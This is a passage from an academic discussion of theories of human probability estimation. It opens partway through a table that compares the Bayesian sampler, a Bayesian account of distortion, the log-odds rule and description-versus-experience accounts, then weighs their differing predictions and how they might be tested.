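| Description and experience | A picture of all the cases helps as much as seeing them one by one | Suggested by a small pilot study |
| Bayesian sampler | Average estimates fall on the far side of 50% from the right answer | Found in the disease problem |
| Bayesian account of distortion | Precision is highest in the middle of the scale | Highest near the ends in three kinds of task |
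| Log-odds rule | Hard to name while γ can vary freely | Fits opposite distortions |

None of these results is decisive. A defender of the older dual-process theory could say, for example, that "choose the larger group" is simple enough to become automatic within minutes. But the defender would then need to specify in advance which rules are that simple, or the theory would fit any outcome.

The sampler and the Bayesian account of distortion both explain why people overestimate small probabilities, but their predictions differ for the very smallest. With ten samples and a b of 1, the sampler gives an average estimate of 8% for an event that never occurs in someone's mental model. Tong and colleagues argue that the distortion disappears at 0% and 100%, which counts against any theory that relies only on a pull towards the middle. A fair test would need events that are extremely rare but not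 obviously impossible, since people can rule out an impossible event without sampling.

The log-odds rule mainly redescribes distortions, but it is useful because it lets researchers compare them across very different tasks on the same scale. "Description" and "experience" also only label experimental conditions until someone specifies what the mind does differently in each. The expertise account of written problems has the same weakness, since it does not yet predict which tool a person will choose.

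Several of these theories could be true together. Someone could estimate from a few patients she remembers when she has to answer quickly, and multiply the stated figures when she has time and knows how. A sampling model would then describe her quick answer, and a dual-process theory would describe when she goes on to calculate. Researchers could test this by repeating the same question among others and checking whether her quick answers vary more than her considered ones.
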